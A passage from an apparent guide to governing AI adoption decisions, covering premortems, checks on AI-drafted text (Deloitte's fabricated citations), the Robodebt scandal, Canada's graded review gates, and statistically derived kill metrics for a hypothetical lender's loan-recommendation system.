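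Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly in 2010. Participants read a plan for a flu epidemic and then assessed it by one of several methods. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons or writing a critique did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is poor, but the experiment could not show whether people made better decisions afterward. The main reason to hold a premortem is that it takes only about an hour and yields possible causes of failure that the team can test. The 1989 result also suggests that the leader should say the project has failed, not that it might fail.

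Reversing each cause then turns it into an assumption. If the lender's officers imagine that reviews took too long, the plan must assume that reviews won't take too long.

| Imagined cause of failure | Assumption for the register | Evidence so far | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers rechecked every figure, and reviews took 30 minutes | Reviews average 20 minutes | None | Head of credit operations | Time officers as they review old files with the recommendation |
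| The lender kept paying for the hours it had freed | The lender can cut or redeploy 167 officer hours a week | None | Finance director | Compare staff rosters before and after a set date |
| The system refused sound firms in trades it had rarely seen | At most 2% of recommendations contain a serious error, including in unfamiliar trades | The vendor's overall figure | Head of credit risk | Count errors by trade in the blind re-review |
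| The vendor replaced the model, and errors rose | The vendor gives notice before any change | A draft contract | Head of purchasing | Check the clause, and repeat the old-file test after each change |

Some causes need narrowing before they become assumptions. A recession would hurt the lender whichever option it chose, so assuming "no recession" doesn't help it choose. But a system trained on data from years of steady growth might misjudge applicants in a recession more than loan officers would, so the useful assumption is that the repayment patterns in the training data still hold.

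### Checking what AI wrote

In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the last instalment of a government contract worth about A$440,000. It had written a report for the employment department on the rules and software behind automated penalties for jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte's corrected version removed those references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that the authors had used GPT-4o, a language model. The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. If so, the recommendations had never depended on the false references, and the report had misled readers about what they were based on.

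Lawyers have made the same mistake many times. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about citations and other material fabricated by AI. By late 2025 it contained several hundred cases. It includes only cases where somebody noticed the fabrication and the court dealt with it, so there must be more. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because the number of filings lawyers draft with AI is unknown.

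A team that uses a language model for its brief should mark every passage the model drafted and every analysis it ran. For each factual claim, a named person should then open the source and note the page that supports it, because a model can attach a false claim to a real document. The team should also record the model, its version and the date, so that someone can find the affected passages if a fault is later discovered in that version.

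A person should recompute each figure from its inputs in a spreadsheet rather than ask the same model to confirm its answer. For the lender, this would show that the arithmetic behind the $750,000 saving is correct, but not where the 20 minutes came from. If the language model supplied that number and nobody has timed an officer, the whole benefit is a guess, and the brief should label it as one.

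These checks catch claims without sources but miss sources that the draft omits. To find omissions, someone has to read the legal advice, the test results and the objections first, then confirm that each appears in the brief with its meaning intact. An omission of this kind, made by people rather than a language model, had very serious consequences in Australia.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Its software followed rules written by people, without machine learning, and the central step was a division. It would not count as AI under the US federal memorandum, which excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on human-defined rules. The failure was in how officials prepared and approved the proposal, and a proposal for a machine-learning system could fail in the same way.

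Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held figures that employers had reported for longer periods, often a whole year. If a person did not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would assign them A$500 of income in every fortnight of the year and calculate that they had been overpaid.

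The Department of Human Services ran the payments and devised the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs what each knew. In November 2014, a policy official at Social Services advised colleagues that the method "does not accord with legislation" and that he could not see how anyone could defend the debts in court. In December, one of the department's lawyers advised more cautiously that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The objections that Social Services sent to Human Services in January 2015 presented the legal advice as confirmation that the method did not accord with the law. That was stronger than the written advice, and attaching the original would have let readers see the difference.

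Human Services had its own chances to find the problem. On the checklist in its draft proposal of December 2014, someone had answered "yes" to whether legal risk had been assessed and "no" to whether the proposal needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about the draft or the checklist. In January the lawyers answered three questions about the online process, but none was about whether averaging was lawful. When staff drafted a question about averaging, a colleague told them to hold it because he thought the department was "very safe" on the policy advice it had.

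The warning did reach ministers once. *Justice for Robodebt*, a set of slides on the case, quotes a February 2015 briefing in which officials reported advice that "legislative change would also be needed". Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes to policy and law.

By 3 March, the new proposal for Cabinet left out the warning and did not mention averaging or legal risks, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Officials wrote that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the way the government assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct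 by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal. He disputed that he had misled them. The commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison.

A reader with both versions could have spotted the problem from the numbers. The February briefing projected 866,857 reviews and savings of A$1.2 billion, and the March proposal projected the same number of reviews and savings of A$1.1 billion. If officials had abandoned averaging, staff would have had to investigate far more cases by hand, and costs would have risen sharply. A decision owner should therefore ask for the previous version of a brief and a list of what has changed. If the new version omits a risk, the author should explain why and show which costs and benefits changed with it.

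The scheme also assumed that people would correct wrong figures, but in the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact. In September 2016, without having properly evaluated those pilots, Human Services went from a release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. Under the old process, staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year. By late January 2017, 76% of the people subject to the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging. Newspapers reported on families who received demands at Christmas and on a young man's suicide.

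The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, five years after the first written warning. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations that can be applied directly to a decision brief. It said officials should attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation, and indicate whether the government's own solicitor has reviewed and agreed with it. For similar savings measures, the departments should document the basis and data sources for their assumptions and give them to the finance department to test. In 2018, an outside law firm had concluded in draft advice that income averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted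 on it. The commission therefore recommended that the departments either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they have not.

A checkbox for legal risk was not enough in 2014 because someone could tick it without consulting a lawyer. An attachment is harder to fake, but it helps only if the decision owner or an independent reviewer reads it.

### The lender's brief

Before testing the system, the hypothetical lender might write a brief like this. The entries about evidence are the weakest, and they determine the recommendation.

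| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to buy, for 18 months, an AI system that recommends approval or refusal on 400 small-business applications a week |
| Decision owner | Chief credit officer |
| Options | Keep the 45-minute review; improve the application form; use AI only to summarise accounts; buy the system |
| Expected benefit | $750,000 if reviews take 20 minutes |
| Evidence | Vendor's tests only; nobody has timed our officers with the system |
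| Assumptions | Reviews average 20 minutes; at most 2% of recommendations contain a serious error; we can redeploy 167 officer hours a week |
| Who may be harmed | Sound firms that we refuse; borrowers who can't repay. At 2%, officers receive eight seriously wrong recommendations a week |
| Legal basis | Open. Counsel will advise in writing on sole traders and notices; we will attach the advice |
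| Costs | $600,000 for the system; $337,500 for blind re-review at 45 minutes a file |
| Dissent | Senior credit officer: "I can't check the accounts properly in 20 minutes." Owner's reply: we will time it |
| Kill metrics | Serious-error rate and average review time; owner sets thresholds before live use |
| Next review | Six weeks from signature, or sooner if the vendor changes the model |
| AI use | A language model drafted the benefit and cost entries; the finance manager recomputed them. Model and version attached |
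| Recommendation | Do not buy yet. On these figures we lose $187,500. Test the system on old files and cost a better form |
| Independent reviewer | "We don't know our present error rate. Measure it in the same test." |
| Risk accepted by | Signature and date, for the test only |

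## Placing review gates and deciding who can stop the decision

Under the fictional lender's brief, the chief credit officer first decides whether to accept the risk of a test, and decides on the purchase later. Review gates split a decision into stages like this, but each gate causes delay, so they belong only before steps that are hard to reverse.

| Gate before | Why this step needs a gate | Evidence due |
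|---|---|---|
| Committing money | The organisation owes the payments whether or not the system works | Its own test results, and the price of leaving early |
| Using live data | A vendor may receive confidential data and keep it | Legal advice, a security check and terms for deletion |
| Affecting real people | Someone may lose a loan, a job or a benefit | Error rates, a fallback and a way to complain |
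| Expanding | The same fault reaches many more people | Results from the smaller stage |
| Changing the model | Earlier test results no longer describe the system | The same tests, repeated on the new version |

Robodebt's sudden growth, before anyone had properly evaluated the pilots, shows why expansion needs a gate.

A pilot still needs a review gate, because its mistakes can harm real people, such as the owners of a small firm wrongly refused a loan it needs. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of amendments to its federal rules, treats a system as in production once it affects real clients, which can include beta testing.

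A vendor may change the model without the buyer doing anything, so the change is easy to miss. Canadian departments must complete a new impact assessment after a significant modification, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A company that buys its system can apply the same rule only if the contract requires the vendor to tell it about changes.

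### What to write down for each gate

The organisation should settle five points before it starts the work that leads up to a gate:

1. the evidence due, and the date by which the decider must have it
2. the pass conditions, with numbers where possible
3. the person who decides
4. the possible outcomes
5. what happens if nobody decides

A team needs to set pass conditions before it sees the results, because once it has seen a 3% error rate, it can usually find reasons why 3% is acceptable. It should also decide in advance how to treat a narrow miss, since most of the arguing will be about those cases.

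Four outcomes are enough for most gates: go, go with conditions, hold and stop. A hold needs an end date, or it becomes a way to avoid saying no. "Go with conditions" suits gaps that can't hurt anyone while they remain open, such as an unfinished manual for a team that starts next month. If the system could harm someone before the condition is met, the decider should choose a hold.

If nobody decides by the deadline, the work should normally stop. Otherwise an executive could approve a system by ignoring an email. For steps that are easy to reverse, it may be better to let a team go ahead with approved tools if nobody objects within ten working days. In either case, a missed deadline should be escalated to the decider's superior.

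### Canada's graded gates

Canada's federal departments use graded review gates under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. The directive covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that make one. The government amended it on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

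The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out a questionnaire that a department completes at the start of design and again before production. The department also updates it when the system's function or scope changes. The 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and the project's share of that maximum determines which of four impact levels it receives. Another 41 questions cover safeguards. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score.

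| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, with two independent reports |
| Human involvement | The system may decide | The system may decide | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approver | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

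The table lists the approvers named in the November 2024 draft. The 2023 version of the directive named the same approvers for the two higher levels but required no approval for the two lower ones. Both texts require a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

The scoring can let good safeguards on paper remove the requirement that a person make the final decision, a weakness that a company should avoid copying. A project with 90 risk points scores 53% and falls into Level III, where that requirement applies. If its safeguards earn the deduction, the score drops to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the project moves to Level II, where it doesn't.

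The other weakness is that a department must choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. On the risk questions, this makes a project look safer the less its team knows about it. Peer reviewers check the answers and should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancy that affects the assessment, but a project that scores low enough for Level I has no peer review. It would be safer to give an unknown answer the highest risk score until somebody finds the answer.

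The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* places peer review after the privacy assessment and before production, and suggests allowing one to three months for it. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live. These rules respond to the government's earlier *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation*, which found that the timing of peer review was unclear and that departments had no duty to publish it. Outsiders can now read the experts' objections, but they still can't work out how often this review gate stops a project, because a department that abandons a system before production may have nothing to publish.

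### Appointing the reviewer and limiting the veto

In Canada, the department that wants the system also chooses its reviewers and may pay them. A consultant who hopes for more work has a reason to review the system leniently. To limit this, the guide treats payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest, which reviewers must disclose. It recommends using experts from outside the department and paying the expert's institution where possible. It also cautions against two departments reviewing each other's projects, since each would have a reason to go easy on the other.

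A company can go further by taking the choice of reviewer away from the proposer. The head of internal audit or the board's risk committee could appoint the reviewer and pay them from a budget that the project's sponsor does not control.

Canada's reviewers can recommend changes to a system but can't veto it. The department either commits to the changes or explains why it won't. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme then considers the reviewers' report and the department's response before launch. In a US federal agency, the official who accepts the risk can likewise sign off despite the reviewer's objections.

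A full veto prevents a determined sponsor from overruling the reviewer's objections, but it also lets the reviewer in effect make the decision without answering for the benefits the organisation loses by refusing. People will blame the reviewer for an approval that goes wrong and will rarely notice a good project that never started, so the reviewer has a strong incentive to refuse. The decision owner can also treat the reviewer's consent as proof that the risk was acceptable.

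A narrow veto avoids much of this. The reviewer could block the decision at a gate if the evidence due there is missing or does not meet the written pass conditions. They could comment on whether the remaining risk is worth taking, but could not block the decision over it. If the decision owner disagreed with a block, they would have to ask the board to change the conditions openly.

### One decider or a committee

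A committee can bring together people who understand the law, the data and the business, and a sponsor will find ten people harder to pressure than one. But committees meet on fixed dates, and no single member answers for the result.

The delays can be serious. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 leaders at "FinCo", a pseudonym for a global financial services firm. FinCo's employees began using unapproved generative AI tools in late 2022, and the firm responded by setting up AI Review Committees. Regional committees considered low- and medium-risk proposals monthly, while a corporate committee considered high-risk ones quarterly.

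One low-risk prototype with no sensitive data took six months to get through review. Employees also needed approval from both the legal team and a committee to open FinGPT, an internal tool the firm had designed for safe experiments. Committee members who argued for caution consistently outnumbered those who argued for new opportunities. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, which spread more widely than before, and the board ordered a redesign.

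The case is better evidence about delay than about harm. It covers one firm, and van der Meulen and colleagues do not count the unapproved tools or any bad projects that the committees stopped. Still, a review gate protects nobody if staff can bypass it, and FinCo's staff had the most reason to do so when the risk was low and the wait was long.

Another highly regulated organisation in the same research sorted its projects into three risk tiers. High-risk projects went to a full committee, medium-risk projects could proceed on platforms with built-in controls, and teams with low-risk projects could use approved tools on their own authority. Staff reviewed short forms to assign the tiers without a meeting, and later rechecked each project in case its risk had grown.

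Another financial firm placed a risk officer inside its data platform team from the first day, and the team later passed a full audit with no findings. An embedded officer can catch problems while they are still easy to fix. But because that officer has helped build the system, someone else must do the independent review.

Most gates probably work best when a committee advises and one named person decides, without waiting for the next meeting. A committee should decide only when the consequences exceed any one executive's remit, as when the Treasury Board decides on Level IV systems. Van der Meulen and colleagues also suggest tracking how long decisions take alongside the number of risk incidents, which would have shown FinCo's problem much sooner.

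### How gates fail

Even a well-placed gate can fail to stop a project. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, examined how the former phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated money to innovation projects. Early on, uncertainty made business cases hard for managers to disprove. Later, managers could more easily get the information to disprove them, but a growing focus on finishing the project discouraged them from updating the case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the project attracted more attention within the company, which appeared to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same patterns in data from a second company.

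An early gate should therefore fund a cheap test that could prove the business case wrong, such as timing officers on old files. At later gates, somebody outside the project should recompute the brief from the latest measurements, because the team will be busy finishing the project. The pass conditions should also specify in advance what happens if the result is bad, so that people don't rescue the project in worried meetings afterwards.

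*Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996) found a related problem in individual decisions. In its experiment, 285 business people from executive MBA programmes managed an imaginary project to develop a car sensor. Top management required a 30% market share and a profit. The participants decided at three stages whether to continue, and everyone saw the same worsening figures.

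| | First decision | Second decision | Third decision, after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 28% | 24% | 19% |
| Annual profit or loss | $2.2 million profit | $0.7 million profit | $1.5 million loss |
| Already spent | $0.5 million | $3.675 million | $15.675 million |
| Cost to continue | $3.175 million | $12 million | $0.25 million |

Commitment generally fell from stage to stage, so bad news had an effect. But participants who had chosen the product themselves were generally more committed than those who had taken over a predecessor's project. Participants were also more committed to a highly innovative sensor than to a minor improvement. Neither difference shrank as the figures got worse. Commitment did not depend on whether the information came from prestigious research firms with a good record or from sales staff with a poor one.

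The participants had no career or money at stake beyond a $200 prize for the best decisions, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real company. The result is still a reason to have someone who did not start the project make the decision at later gates. It also suggests that commissioning a report from a more prestigious firm may not be enough to stop a failing project.

Gates can also stop projects that would have succeeded. *Get fat fast*, a study of Stage-Gate, examines this risk for projects where teams usually underestimate the workload at the start. An AI system may look poor in its first test because nobody has cleaned the data yet. In that case, putting the project on hold would be better than stopping it.

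An auditor can spot several kinds of failure from a gate's records:

- **Nobody ever refuses.** If a sound gate would stop one proposal in ten, the chance of 30 in a row passing is only about 4%. Teams may have withdrawn their weak proposals beforehand, so the auditor should count withdrawals and holds as well. If there are few of those either, an outsider should re-read a sample of the approved proposals and say which they would have stopped.
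- **Conditions stay open.** A "go with conditions" becomes a plain "go" if nobody checks. Each condition needs an owner and a date, and the approval should lapse if the date passes.
- **Evidence arrives after approval.** The auditor can compare the date on each test report with the date of the signature. A reviewer with a narrow veto can prevent this by refusing to open the gate until the reports are in.
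- **Work goes on without approval.** Staff may have started early or found another tool. The organisation should stop any risky work, then find out whether the gate was too slow for the risk involved.

### The lender's four gates

The lender needs a gate before each of four steps: a trial on past files, silent running beside the officers, use on 10% of live files, and full use. In silent running, the system makes a recommendation on every live application, but the officers don't see it.

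| Gate before | Evidence due | Pass conditions | Decider | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial on past files | Signed brief; legal advice on using the files; a contract for the test only | Counsel has no objection; the brief defines a serious error | Chief credit officer | No trial |
| 2. Silent running | Results on 1,000 past files; timed reviews; the cost of a better form | At most 12 serious errors; reviews within the time limit in the brief | Chief credit officer | Hold, then chief executive after ten working days |
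| 3. 10% of live files | Four weeks of silent running, with 400 blind re-reviews | At most 8 serious errors; written legal advice; notices ready | Chief credit officer | Silent running ends |
| 4. Full use | Ten weeks on 40 files a week, all re-reviewed blind | At most 8 serious errors in the recommendations; reviews within the limit; a working fallback | Board's risk committee | All files return to the 45-minute review |

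The chief credit officer remains the decision owner and signs for the risk at Gate 4. But by then the officer will have approved the project three times, so the board's risk committee should decide whether the project continues. The committee also appoints the independent reviewer, who can block any gate if evidence is missing.

Gate 2 allows only 12 errors in 1,000 files, although the lender's 2% ceiling equals 20, because a system that exceeds the ceiling can pass a test by luck. If the limit were 20, a system with a true error rate of 2.5% would pass almost one time in five. With the limit at 12, even a system whose true rate is exactly 2% passes only about 4% of the time.

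The stricter limit also rejects some good systems. One with a true error rate of 1% would fail about one time in five. The lender can reject fewer good systems by treating 13 to 20 errors as a hold and allowing one more sample of 1,000 files, with the same limit of 12. A system with a 1% error rate then passes more than 95% of the time, and one with a 2% rate still passes only about 6% of the time. These figures assume that the lender draws the files at random and that one error does not make another more likely.

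Re-reviewing 1,000 files at 45 minutes each takes 750 officer hours and costs $45,000. The same work would also measure the officers' current error rate, which the independent reviewer asked for. Once the lender has spent the money, nobody should use that expense as an argument for continuing.

The time limit is harder to set. If the only aim is to save money, it has to be under 14 minutes. At the expected 20 minutes, the loss in the brief is $6.25 per application. The chief credit officer might reasonably pay that for quicker answers to applicants and set the limit at 20 minutes. But the brief must include that reason, and a target for how much quicker the answers should be, before anyone times the officers. Passing Gate 4 would then also require that applicants in the 10% group get their answers that much sooner.

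Silent running tests whether the system performs as well on current applications as it did on old ones. Its sample of 400 is too small to confirm an error rate below 2%, but a system with a true error rate of 4% would have only about a 1 in 50 chance of staying within the limit of 8 errors. Officers don't see the recommendations, so a failure at this stage harms no applicant.

The 10% stage is the first to affect applicants. The lender should choose the 40 files a week at random, so that officers can't pick easy ones for the system. The other 60 weekly blind re-reviews can cover files that officers handled without the system, for comparison. At an error rate of 2%, officers would receive about eight seriously wrong recommendations in ten weeks, compared with 80 in full use. Eight is too few to estimate how often officers catch such errors.

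Silent running and the 10% stage last 14 weeks, and at $8,000 a week the system would cost $112,000 in that time while saving almost nothing. The lender should ask the vendor for a separate test contract and start the 18-month contract only after Gate 4. If the vendor refuses, the lender would have to commit the money much earlier, and the risk committee should decide whether to do that before anyone signs. The finance director should also wait until after Gate 4 to cut or redeploy the 167 officer hours, because the fallback needs them.

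If the vendor changes the model, the lender repeats the trial on past files and then the silent running before any officer sees the new version's recommendations. The lender can reuse the 1,000 files as long as it has never given the vendor their outcomes.

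## Choosing kill metrics and setting their thresholds

A review gate catches problems only when somebody has to approve something, so kill metrics cover the time between gates and after the last one. The invented lender would still have 75 weeks of loan decisions ahead after its last gate, and a system that passed every test could get worse in any of those weeks.

An organisation can write a kill metric in five steps:

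1. Take an assumption from the register, such as "at most 2% of recommendations contain a serious error".
2. Find an observation that would show it to be false. For the lender, this is the number of serious errors that staff find in the weekly blind re-review.
3. Set a threshold, with a date or time window.
4. Name the source of the data and the person who supplies it.
5. Decide whether crossing the threshold halts the system or triggers a review.

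Vague assumptions fail at the second step. Product on Purpose gives "if it's clearly not working" as an example of a condition that people will reinterpret under pressure. To test a draft metric, the organisation can give it and some made-up data to two people who disagree about the project. If they can't agree on whether the data cross the threshold, the metric needs rewriting.

Duke's stopping rules pair "a state and a date", as the podcast Coaching for Leaders also recommends. Without a date, a team can wait indefinitely for a result that always seems close. Duke also uses limits that apply at any time, such as her poker rule, quoted by Drake, of leaving the table once she has lost $2,000. The lender needs deadlines for metrics that should improve, such as review time, and standing limits for metrics that should not get worse, such as the error rate.

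A halt is appropriate when a metric directly measures harm that would continue while people discussed it. A review is better when the signal could have an innocent explanation. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 12*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, requires agencies to choose several complementary metrics. It warns that a single metric can give false confidence and that irrelevant metrics can cause false incidents. It sets no thresholds, so each agency must set its own.

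### Early and late indicators

Judging a lending system by loan defaults would take about a year, and by then the lender would have handled 20,000 of its 30,000 applications. Defaults also don't measure how many applicants the system wrongly refused.

The blind re-review produces a result within a week, but it measures whether another officer disagrees with the recommendation, not whether the firm repays. The lender should therefore use late indicators to check the early ones. Once the first loans default, it can compare the approved files that re-reviewers marked as errors with those they passed. If both groups default equally often, the re-review is a poor predictor of default, and the lender needs a better early indicator.

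Changes in the applications, which statisticians call drift in the input data, can give an even earlier warning. Each week, the lender can compare the trades, loan sizes and regions of its applicants with those in the 1,000 past files it used for testing. If restaurants made up 5% of the test files and now make up 15% of applications, the test is weaker evidence of how the system performs on current applications. Drift should trigger a review rather than a halt, because it doesn't prove that the system is making mistakes.

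Comparing inputs won't reveal a change in how applicants behave. In a recession, firms may repay less often even if their accounts look the same as before. The lender would notice this only from missed payments, or from officers who know about the recession and judge the files differently.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Halting and continuing can both be mistakes. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to compare the consequences of the two errors, such as missing a cyberattack and treating a legitimate user as a threat. A short formula turns that comparison into a threshold.

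Let F be the loss from a needless halt, M the loss from missing a failure, and p the probability that the system has failed. Halting loses F if the system is sound, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Continuing loses M if the system has failed, so its expected loss is p × M. Halting has the lower expected loss when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M).

Suppose a needless halt lasts two weeks while staff investigate, and the lender loses $10,000 of savings a week, so F is $20,000. Suppose also that a failure means the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%, and that the lender would take ten weeks to notice a failure it had missed. Officers would receive an extra 12 seriously wrong recommendations a week, or 120 in all. If they acted on half of them, at an average cost of $3,000 to the lender or the applicant, M would be $180,000. The threshold is then 20,000/200,000, or 10%. The lender should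 halt even if there is almost a 90% chance that nothing is wrong, because missing a failure costs nine times as much as a needless halt.

The lender needs a starting estimate to convert the re-review's error count into a probability. Suppose that, after the gates, it believes there is a 1 in 20 chance that the true error rate is 5%, and that otherwise the rate is 2%. Finding four errors in 100 files raises the chance of failure to about 9%, and finding five raises it to about 21%. The rule would be to halt at five errors.

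The $3,000 is the least certain of these figures, but the rule isn't very sensitive to it. If each error cost only $1,000, M would fall to $60,000 and the threshold would rise to 25%. The lender would then halt at six errors instead of five.

### When the savings no longer cover the cost

The financial threshold is easier to derive. The system costs as much per file as 20 minutes of officer time, so reviews may take at most 25 minutes instead of 45.

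A halt at that threshold saves money only if the lender can still avoid paying for the system. At 26 minutes, the system saves $7,600 a week and costs $8,000, so canceling it avoids a loss of $400 a week. If the lender owes the full price either way, a halt gives up the $7,600 without reducing what it pays. The lender should therefore apply this metric before it signs the 18-month contract, and negotiate early cancellation dates.

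Counting the blind re-review lowers the limit to under 14 minutes. If the lender accepts a loss to give applicants quicker answers, its target for waiting times also needs a deadline, such as "if the median wait has not fallen by two days by week ten, we do not sign".

### The danger of looking every week

"Halt if 5 of 100 files are wrong" is a reasonable rule for one week's sample. If the true error rate is 2%, a week's sample will contain five or more errors about 5% of the time. But the lender would apply the rule every week, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 74% over 26 weeks and about 98% over the full 75 weeks.

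The same rule also often misses a real failure. If the error rate rises to 5%, it triggers the rule in only about 56% of weeks. Raising the threshold to eight errors cuts the chance of a false alarm over 26 weeks to about 2%, but a 5% error rate then triggers the rule in only about 13% of weeks.

The weakness is that the rule uses only one week's results at a time. Four errors a week for seven weeks would never trigger it, although 28 errors in 700 files would be strong evidence that the rate is above 2%.

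Weekly checks also reduce the cost of waiting. The 10% threshold applies if a lender that doesn't halt would miss the failure for ten weeks. If the lender will check again next week, waiting costs only a tenth as much, $18,000, and the threshold rises to about 53%. The lender can then wait for stronger evidence, as long as it combines the results from each week.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a way to do this during the Second World War. His sequential probability ratio test lets an inspector look at the results as often as they like and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For the lender, it works as follows:

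1. Choose an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, here 2% and 5%.
2. Choose the risks of being wrong. The lender accepts a 5% risk of halting a system whose true rate is 2%, and a 10% risk of passing one whose true rate is 5%.
3. Start with a ratio of 1 and update it after each file. A serious error is 2.5 times as likely at a 5% rate as at a 2% rate, so multiply the ratio by 2.5. A correct recommendation is slightly less likely at 5%, so multiply by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969.
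4. Halt if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05, which is 18. Accept the 2% rate if the ratio falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05), about 0.105. Otherwise, check more files.

One error counts for a lot, and it takes about 29 correct files to cancel it out.

Logarithms turn the rule into a count of errors, so staff don't have to multiply ratios every week. Each error adds 0.916 to the logarithm of the ratio, each correct file subtracts 0.0311, and the halting level of 18 becomes 2.890. With k errors in n files, the lender halts when 0.916k − 0.0311(n − k) is at least 2.890, which means when k reaches 3.05 + 0.0328n. The same steps give a lower limit of −2.38 + 0.0328n.

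| Files checked so far | Halt at this many errors | Accept the 2% rate at this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 4 |
| 300 | 13 | 7 |
| 400 | 17 | 10 |

On average, the test needs about 165 files if the true rate is 2% and about 145 if it is 5%. A fixed-sample test with the same risks would need about 300. The halting level, a ratio of 18, also fits the lender's costs fairly well. It raises a 1 in 20 chance of failure to about 49%, close to the 53% at which halting becomes cheaper than waiting another week.

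The test is most useful to the lender when 10% of live files go through the system. Gate 4 allows 8 errors in 400 files, but the lender checks that limit only after ten weeks. With the sequential test, the lender would stop at 5 errors in the first 40 files, 6 in the first 80 or 7 in the first 120. An early "accept" should not count as passing Gate 4, which requires stronger evidence than this test provides.

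### Monitoring without an end date

Wald's test is used to decide once whether the error rate is nearer 2% or 5%, and it assumes that the rate stays the same. If the lender kept adding to the same count during full use, a long run of good weeks would hide a later failure. Suppose the system made 40 errors in its first 2,000 files, a rate of 2%, and the rate then jumped to 5%. The halting line at that point is 69 errors and rises by more than three a week, so the count would take about 17 more weeks to reach it. During those weeks, officers would receive about 200 extra serious errors.

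The cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero. Each week, the lender adds the number of errors in its 100 files to a running score and subtracts three, which lies between the two errors it expects from a sound system and the five it expects from a failing one. If the result is negative, the lender resets it to zero, so a run of good weeks can't offset errors that come later.

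A review trigger at 4 and a halt at 7 would work like this:

| Week | Errors in 100 files | Running score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Review |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | Halt |

If the true rate stays at 2%, the chance of a needless halt over the 75 weeks is about 7%, compared with 98% for the weekly rule. If the rate jumps to 5%, the score reaches 7 after about four weeks on average. The weekly rule would usually catch the jump in about two weeks, but by then staff might have seen too many false alarms to take it seriously. The review trigger gives an earlier warning than the score, after two or three weeks at a 5% rate. At 2%, it goes off only about once in 90 weeks.

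Like the limits at the gates, these figures assume random sampling and independent errors. One bad update could produce many similar errors at once, and the score would then rise faster. The figures also assume that the re-reviewers are right. If re-reviewers wrongly marked 1% of good files as serious errors, a system with a true rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of about 3%, and the weekly rule would raise a false alarm in about 18% of weeks. A second officer should therefore confirm each error before it counts.

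### Thresholds for separate groups

An overall error rate can look acceptable while the rate for one group of applicants is much higher. Suppose 10% of applications come from trades the system has rarely handled, and 12% of its recommendations for them are seriously wrong. If the rate for everyone else is 1%, the overall rate is 2.1%, which would barely change the running score.

Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, makes the same point about systems that perform well on average but erratically for some groups. He also argues that many organisations report such problems but have no rules for restricting or halting the system. Alsayed works for an AI assurance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but that interest does not affect the arithmetic.

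Small groups provide little data. A random sample of 100 files would include about ten from the unfamiliar trades, and at a 12% error rate, three or more of those ten would be wrong in about 11% of weeks. If the lender re-reviews 20 extra files from those trades each week, making 30, three or more would be wrong in about 72% of weeks at the same error rate. At a 2% error rate, three or more of the 30 would be wrong in about 2% of weeks. The extra files cost $900 a week, and staff should keep them out of the main count so that it remains a random sample.

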